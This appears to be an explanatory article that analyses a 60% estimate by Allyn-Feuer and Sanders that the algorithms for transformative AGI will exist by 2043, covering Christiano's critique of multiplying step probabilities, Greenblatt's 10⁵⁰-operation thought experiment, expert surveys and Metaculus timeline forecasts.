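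Data could be a further obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it. As with the camp counsellor, how much the shortage matters depends on whether AI researchers could find a method that needs fewer examples.

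Public results had not shown a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method as the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, which is intended partly to detect sudden accelerations. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and that pace was continuing as of July 2026, according to Wiblin. If AI were driving its own improvement, the pace should keep increasing. A single increase in pace followed by a steady climb looks more like the effect of a new training method. The steady climb also took a lot of extra hardware, with the world's supply of AI computing power tripling every year. In September 2026, both Forethought and Patel and Han still discussed the automation of AI research as a future development. However, the index covers only released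 models, so it would be slow to show a change inside a company.

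## How likely the algorithms are by 2043: the estimates compared

The waiting-time argument estimates how soon the next big advance might come, on the assumption that AI needs one. The 60% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also covers the possibility that the algorithms come from improving existing methods. Most other published estimates measure something different from both, so it helps to split the 60% into its parts before comparing it with them.

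### Needing a breakthrough and finding one

Let n be the chance that transformative AGI needs an algorithmic breakthrough, and f the chance that somebody finds the breakthrough by 2043 if AGI does need one. The algorithms can then arrive in two ways. Either AGI needs no breakthrough, which has probability 1 − n, or it needs one and somebody finds it, which has probability n × f. Together,

chance of having the algorithms = (1 − n) + n × f

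With n = 0.8 and f = 0.5, this gives 0.2 + 0.4, or 60%. If AGI is as likely as not to need a breakthrough (n = 0.5), and f is 0.64, as estimated from the waiting time for another transformer, it gives 0.5 + 0.32, or 82%.

The formula's estimate is slightly too high, since it assumes that ordinary improvements, if they are enough, will be ready by 2043. The formula also needs a starting date. For a forecast from 2023, n refers to the methods of 2023, while a forecaster in late 2026 can count reasoning training as already found.

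Many other pairs of n and f also give 60%, since the chance of failure, n × (1 − f), only has to equal 0.4. For each f calculated from the waiting-time formula, the table shows the n that gives 60%, which is how sure a person has to be that AGI needs an advance of that size.

| What is missing | Chance of finding it by 2043 (f) | n that gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One advance like the transformer | 64% | None: even n = 100% gives 64% |
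| One advance like modern deep learning | 50% | 80% |
| Two advances like the transformer | 41% | 68% |
| One advance like multi-layer networks | 21% | 51% |

So 60% is too low for someone who accepts the waiting-time formula and thinks AGI needs at most one more advance as large as the transformer. It suits someone who expects several such advances to be missing, or one much larger one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't split their 60% into n and f. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders wrote that it felt clear to him that the algorithms and data for AGI did not yet exist. If he meant that n was close to 1, his f was close to 60%. But he may have thought ordinary refinement could supply some of what was missing, in which case his n and f were both lower.

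### Why 60%

In that discussion, Sanders gave several reasons for optimism about algorithms: progress was promising, investment was rising, and GPT-4 was already speeding up his own programming. He also granted that slow past progress is poor evidence of slow future progress, since an exponential curve looks flat at the start.

On the other hand, he thought that twenty years was a short time, that much easier problems were taking longer, and that AI scientists had long been overconfident about the pace of progress. He added that other people had been just as overconfident that certain things would never happen. He concluded that the algorithms would probably exist by 2043 and called forecasts above 60% "completely reasonable", though he struggled to justify anything near 100%.

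The argument from easier problems is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, at least for driving and walking. The record of overconfidence may also be less bad than it sounds. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* quotes research which found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate even that period's hype.

### The other nine steps

The paper accepts figures above 60% as reasonable, but using one would change its overall result little. The last column below shows what the overall chance would be if each step in turn were certain and the others stayed the same.

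| Step | Estimate | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 0.7% |
| Far more chips and electricity | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.4% |
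| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |
| **All ten multiplied** | **0.4%** | |

If both software steps were given a 100% chance, the paper's overall estimate would still be only about 1.7%. Most of its pessimism comes from other steps, above all the cost of running the AI. So a reader could reject all the paper's claims about missing algorithms and still agree that transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

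If the algorithms already existed today, the probability would be a little higher than 0.7%, because developers would have about sixteen years for everything else. The later estimates assume that somebody finds the algorithms before 2043, possibly quite late, leaving less time.

The cost step is also partly about algorithms, since a more efficient one is cheaper to run. If the first three steps are set to 100%, the overall chance rises to about 10%, the bottom of the range that the contest's judges gave. The paper bases its 16% for the cost step largely on its estimate of the brain's computation, which is roughly a million operations a second for each synapse, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for the whole brain. In the discussion, Sanders said he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower that estimate. He reckoned that making it 10 to 100 times smaller would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step,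 which would raise the overall chance to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

Multiplying ten probabilities gives a small result unless nearly all of them are high, and the paper acknowledges that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of its steps is about 58%. That mean would have to be 79% to give an overall probability of 10%, and 92% to give 45%, the most optimistic judge's figure.

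One commenter suspected a "multiple stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the mistake of breaking an event into so many stages that it seems nearly impossible. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump would fail at one of six stages to the Republican nomination. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's post relied on only two examples, too few to show that the method generally misleads people.

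Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger and tried to avoid it by making each estimate conditional on success in the earlier steps. For example, they give 46% for chips and electricity, much higher than they would without that condition, because they expect investors to build factories and power plants far faster once AGI looks close.

### What the 60% is a probability of

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a long critique in the same discussion. He had trouble seeing exactly what the 60% probability referred to.

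Christiano objects that slow progress with self-driving cars and robots proves nothing if the question is whether, by 2043, there will be algorithms that could produce AGI with some amount of computation, however large. His reason is that nobody has ever tried these tasks with unlimited computation. Poor performance often turns out to be caused by a shortage of computation.

Suppose instead that it means algorithms about as efficient as the brain. Cars and robots are still weak evidence, since they have far less computing power than a brain. Christiano worked this out for driving, using the paper's own numbers:

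1. The paper gave a 60% chance of having the algorithms and, on his reading, a 20% chance that they would need a thousandth of the computation a brain uses. So there was about a 12% chance that a computer with 10¹⁷ operations a second could do everything a brain does by 2043.
2. Driving uses perhaps a tenth of the brain, which brings the requirement down to 10¹⁶ operations a second.
3. The self-driving cars of 2023 had, he thought, about 10¹⁴.

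If the paper was right about the brain, those cars had almost no chance of driving well whatever their algorithms, so their failure couldn't also show that the algorithms were missing. Christiano granted that the paper never made this claim about cars and that he had probably gone too far in attributing it to the authors. But his point about counting the evidence twice doesn't depend on what they intended.

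The argument has grown stronger since then, because Waymo's cars now have a better injury record than the average driver where they operate. Unless the cars carry far more computing power than Christiano assumed, machines can drive well with a tiny fraction of what the paper's brain estimate suggests is needed. This is a reason to raise the paper's 16% for running costs as well as its 60% for algorithms.

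Christiano had himself been too optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2017 he expected that by mid-2023 people would be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities, but the actual number was at most one. Waymo reached 13 or 14 cities in September 2026, about three years later than he had expected. In 2023 he put the chance at roughly 80% that within ten years a car would drive as well as a tourist in a random American city, which is harder than running a taxi service in cities the company has mapped.

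Sanders replied that he had realistic amounts of time and computation in mind. This rules out the reading with unlimited computation, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, who thinks that algorithms and computation mostly trade off against each other. He guesses that the methods of 2013 could do more or less anything that those of 2023 could, given much more computation and a lot of fiddling. On this view, better algorithms gradually reduce the computation needed, so there is no natural point at which "the algorithms" have arrived.

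Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, recalls that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big (quoted in Willison, 2024). He says GPT-3 then showed that a larger model got better at a wide range of tasks, and better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". He adds that this might not last forever.

The trade-off between computation and algorithms is probably real, but it becomes expensive. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that by 2023 an LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much computation as an early transformer. If that is right, an LSTM could perhaps do what a transformer does, as Christiano would expect, but no company could have paid for the computation. The transformer was still a breakthrough at realistic cost, so n and f remain meaningful.

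### Adding up and multiplying

Christiano's other main objection is to multiplying the probabilities of the paper's steps, because he thinks that for many of them a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. For example, algorithms that need a tenth of the expected computation would make up for factories that produce a tenth of the expected chips. Suppose five factors are each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected. The chance that all five turn out better is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%. But if only their total matters, the chance that it is better than expected is 50%.

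Sanders denied making this mistake and pointed out that the probabilities were conditional. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and he is right about the mathematics. In his example, multiplying the conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that every factor turns out well, but that isn't the chance of AGI if AGI could also arrive when one or two factors turn out badly.

Sanders had a better answer for the hardware steps. The paper averages over a wide range of possible computing needs to get one probability, so it does allow for a very efficient algorithm that needs few chips. Christiano acknowledged in an addition to his first comment that he had been unfair on this point. He still couldn't see what else the 60% and the 40% could measure if the cost step already covered how good the algorithms might be.

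The objection also applies to the five steps about derailment. A war wouldn't make AGI impossible, and Sanders explained that the 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043. Christiano replied that war is then one of many factors that change the expected date, and that the list should also include some that bring the date forward. Another commenter thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The paper has no separate step for events that would speed up AGI, although Sanders says its estimates already assume AI will speed up investment and progress as AGI gets closer.

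Christiano and Sanders both recognised that their biggest disagreement was over how much AI would speed up progress. Christiano expects AI to automate research and development first. That would improve algorithms, chips and robots together, so success in one step would make success in the others far more likely. Sanders expects a smaller effect. He supposes that AI research depends half on labour and half on capital such as computers, and argues that even quadrupling labour productivity might not change much. In the standard economic formula for equal shares, output grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour gives twice the output.

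He made a similar argument about AI that is as capable as a person and costs as much. Companies could hire more of the millions of clever people who don't work on AI research today but choose not to, so he concluded that the constraint is money. He admitted that this ignores how easily an AI can be copied. The argument also depends on the AI's price. If an AI did a researcher's work for 3% of the salary, roughly the ratio Redwood Research found for METR's software tasks, the same budget would buy over thirty times as much labour.

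Sanders asked Christiano for his own ten probabilities. Christiano declined because he didn't know what the ten events meant.

### The methods of 2013 with 10⁵⁰ operations

If computation can replace better algorithms, enough of it should make even old methods sufficient. To put numbers on this idea, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, imagined training a single network with more than 10²⁵ weights, using about 10⁵⁰ operations on chips he knew to be physically impossible. The network would learn to predict all the data people have ever produced, as raw bytes, while also learning by reinforcement to play every game. Developers would then train it briefly on whatever tasks they wanted it to do.

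He gave this plan a 50% chance of producing AGI with the methods of 2013 (a gigantic LSTM) and an 80% chance with those of 2023 (something like a hugely enlarged GPT-4). He thought there was perhaps a 90% chance that the 2023 methods were enough with that much computation, under this plan or another. His main worry about the 2013 methods was that the network would be extremely clever but nobody would yet know how to get useful work out of it.

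Sanders put the chance of success on the first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a per cent. By AGI he meant a system that can handle situations far outside its training data. A network of that size might instead memorise every file and win its games by exploiting programming errors, neither of which would help it in the real world. Greenblatt thought the network wouldn't have to generalise very far, because existing data covers almost everything people do.

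Greenblatt's 90% assumes a budget of 10⁵⁰ operations, more than 300 trillion times the top of the range that Sanders used in the same discussion for training an early AGI (3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵). Because n concerns realistic cost, the 90% can't be read as 1 − n, and it doesn't show that a breakthrough is very unlikely to be necessary. If AGI needed 10⁵⁰ operations with existing methods, a breakthrough would be essential.

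### What a share of experts can show

The most quoted figure on whether current methods are enough comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The 76% is the share of respondents who thought scaling was unlikely to be enough, not an average of their probabilities, so n could be higher or lower. If those respondents all put the chance that scaling is enough at 30%, and the other 24% put it at 60%, the average is 37% and n is about 63%. If the two groups instead put it at 5% and 55%, n is about 83%.

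The question also set no deadline or price, and respondents could interpret "current approaches" as language models alone or as deep learning in general. Someone who expects AGI from a few new training techniques could have given the same answer as someone who thinks neural networks can't lead to AGI. Even a well-measured n would give only half of what the formula needs, since the survey didn't ask how soon a breakthrough might come.

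Few individuals have given a direct estimate. Thane Ruthenis did in September 2025, in a comment on Zvi (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He put the chance that language models scale up to a transformative technology, for good or ill, at about 20%. If current methods means only language models, his n is about 80%. He gave no estimate of f, but an f of 50% would give him an overall estimate of 60%, the same as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

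Well-known researchers and company heads seldom give such numbers, but judging by their statements, a high n can go with very different views of f. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems might conceivably be the whole of an AGI system, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs were needed. Sam Altman of OpenAI bets that another architecture as good as the transformer remains to be found. Ilya Sutskever thinks research has to take over from scaling, and in November 2025 he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. All three seem to think a breakthrough is probable or at least valuable, and none sounds pessimistic about finding one.

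Yann LeCun still rejected language models in September 2026, but he is trying to build the alternative himself. Gary Marcus, who disputed that month that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, also wants a different approach, one that uses explicit symbols. By contrast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, which suggests that he either puts n low or is confident that AI will find whatever is missing.

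Most of these people, including LeCun and Amodei, are raising money for the approach they recommend. Their dates have also slipped. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei once expected something much like AGI in two to three years, and gave the same estimate 20 months later.

### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are far more common than estimates of n or f. They disagree by decades, partly because they concern different events. The table includes forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. It also includes three questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts.

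| Forecaster and date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, early 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
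| Metaculus, November 2025 | Transformative AI | November 2039 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

None of these events is transformative AGI as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it. Most leave out physical work, the $25-an-hour price, or both. Forecasts on the same website differ by eleven years depending on the question.

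Even small changes in a question's wording can change the forecast. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate all human jobs by 2116. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2047. The two events are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so it is unwise to rely heavily on either.

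The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. On Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the middle half of the forecast ran from 2030 to 2060, and the forecast gave an 11.7% chance of a date after 2100. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and their chance by 2043 must be lower.

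A date reveals neither n nor f, because it depends on everything else that has to happen. If r is the chance that all the other conditions hold once the algorithms exist, then

chance of AGI by 2043 = ((1 − n) + n × f) × r

Two people can both give AGI a 40% chance by 2043 but disagree about whether it needs new algorithms. One may think existing methods are enough (n = 0) but see only a 40% chance that chips, robots and regulation will allow AGI in time. The other may be certain that AGI needs a breakthrough, see a 40% chance of finding it in time, and expect no other obstacles.

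A forecast of when AGI will arrive gives only a minimum for the probability of the algorithms, because nobody can consistently think AGI is more likely than the algorithms it needs. The most optimistic contest judge gave AGI a 45% chance, and so must have given the algorithms at least 45%. The experts in the 2026 survey may have given the algorithms less than that or almost 100%. Both positions are compatible with a 60% chance for the algorithms.

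People who agree about future test scores can still give very different dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about real work. In the forecasting survey that the article analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 test results about as well as people who expected it later, so good short-term forecasts don't yet show whose date to believe.

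Some forecasters derive their dates mainly from trends. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, extends the growth of METR's time horizon at one doubling every 170 days. Such a trend already includes the effect of any new methods that helped produce it, such as reasoning training. Extending it assumes either that no more inventions are needed or that they will keep coming at the same rate, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide which.

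The trends also change as new models come out. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for its milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, after switching to METR's revised measurements and adding new models. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular after the first reasoning models, became less popular in the second half of 2025 and regained popularity in early 2026, while AI steadily became a bit more useful every month.

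Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a long wait followed by rapid change. Their paper gives transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043 and a 41% chance by 2100. Sanders guessed, "without much thought", that the chance by 2053 was 3%, because ten more years would allow time to build chip factories, collect data and recover from setbacks. He said he was much more open-minded about forty years than about twenty. Neither he nor Allyn-Feuer appears to have published a revised estimate since 2023, so their 60% estimate for the algorithms predates reasoning models and the expansion of Waymo's public rides beyond two or three cities.
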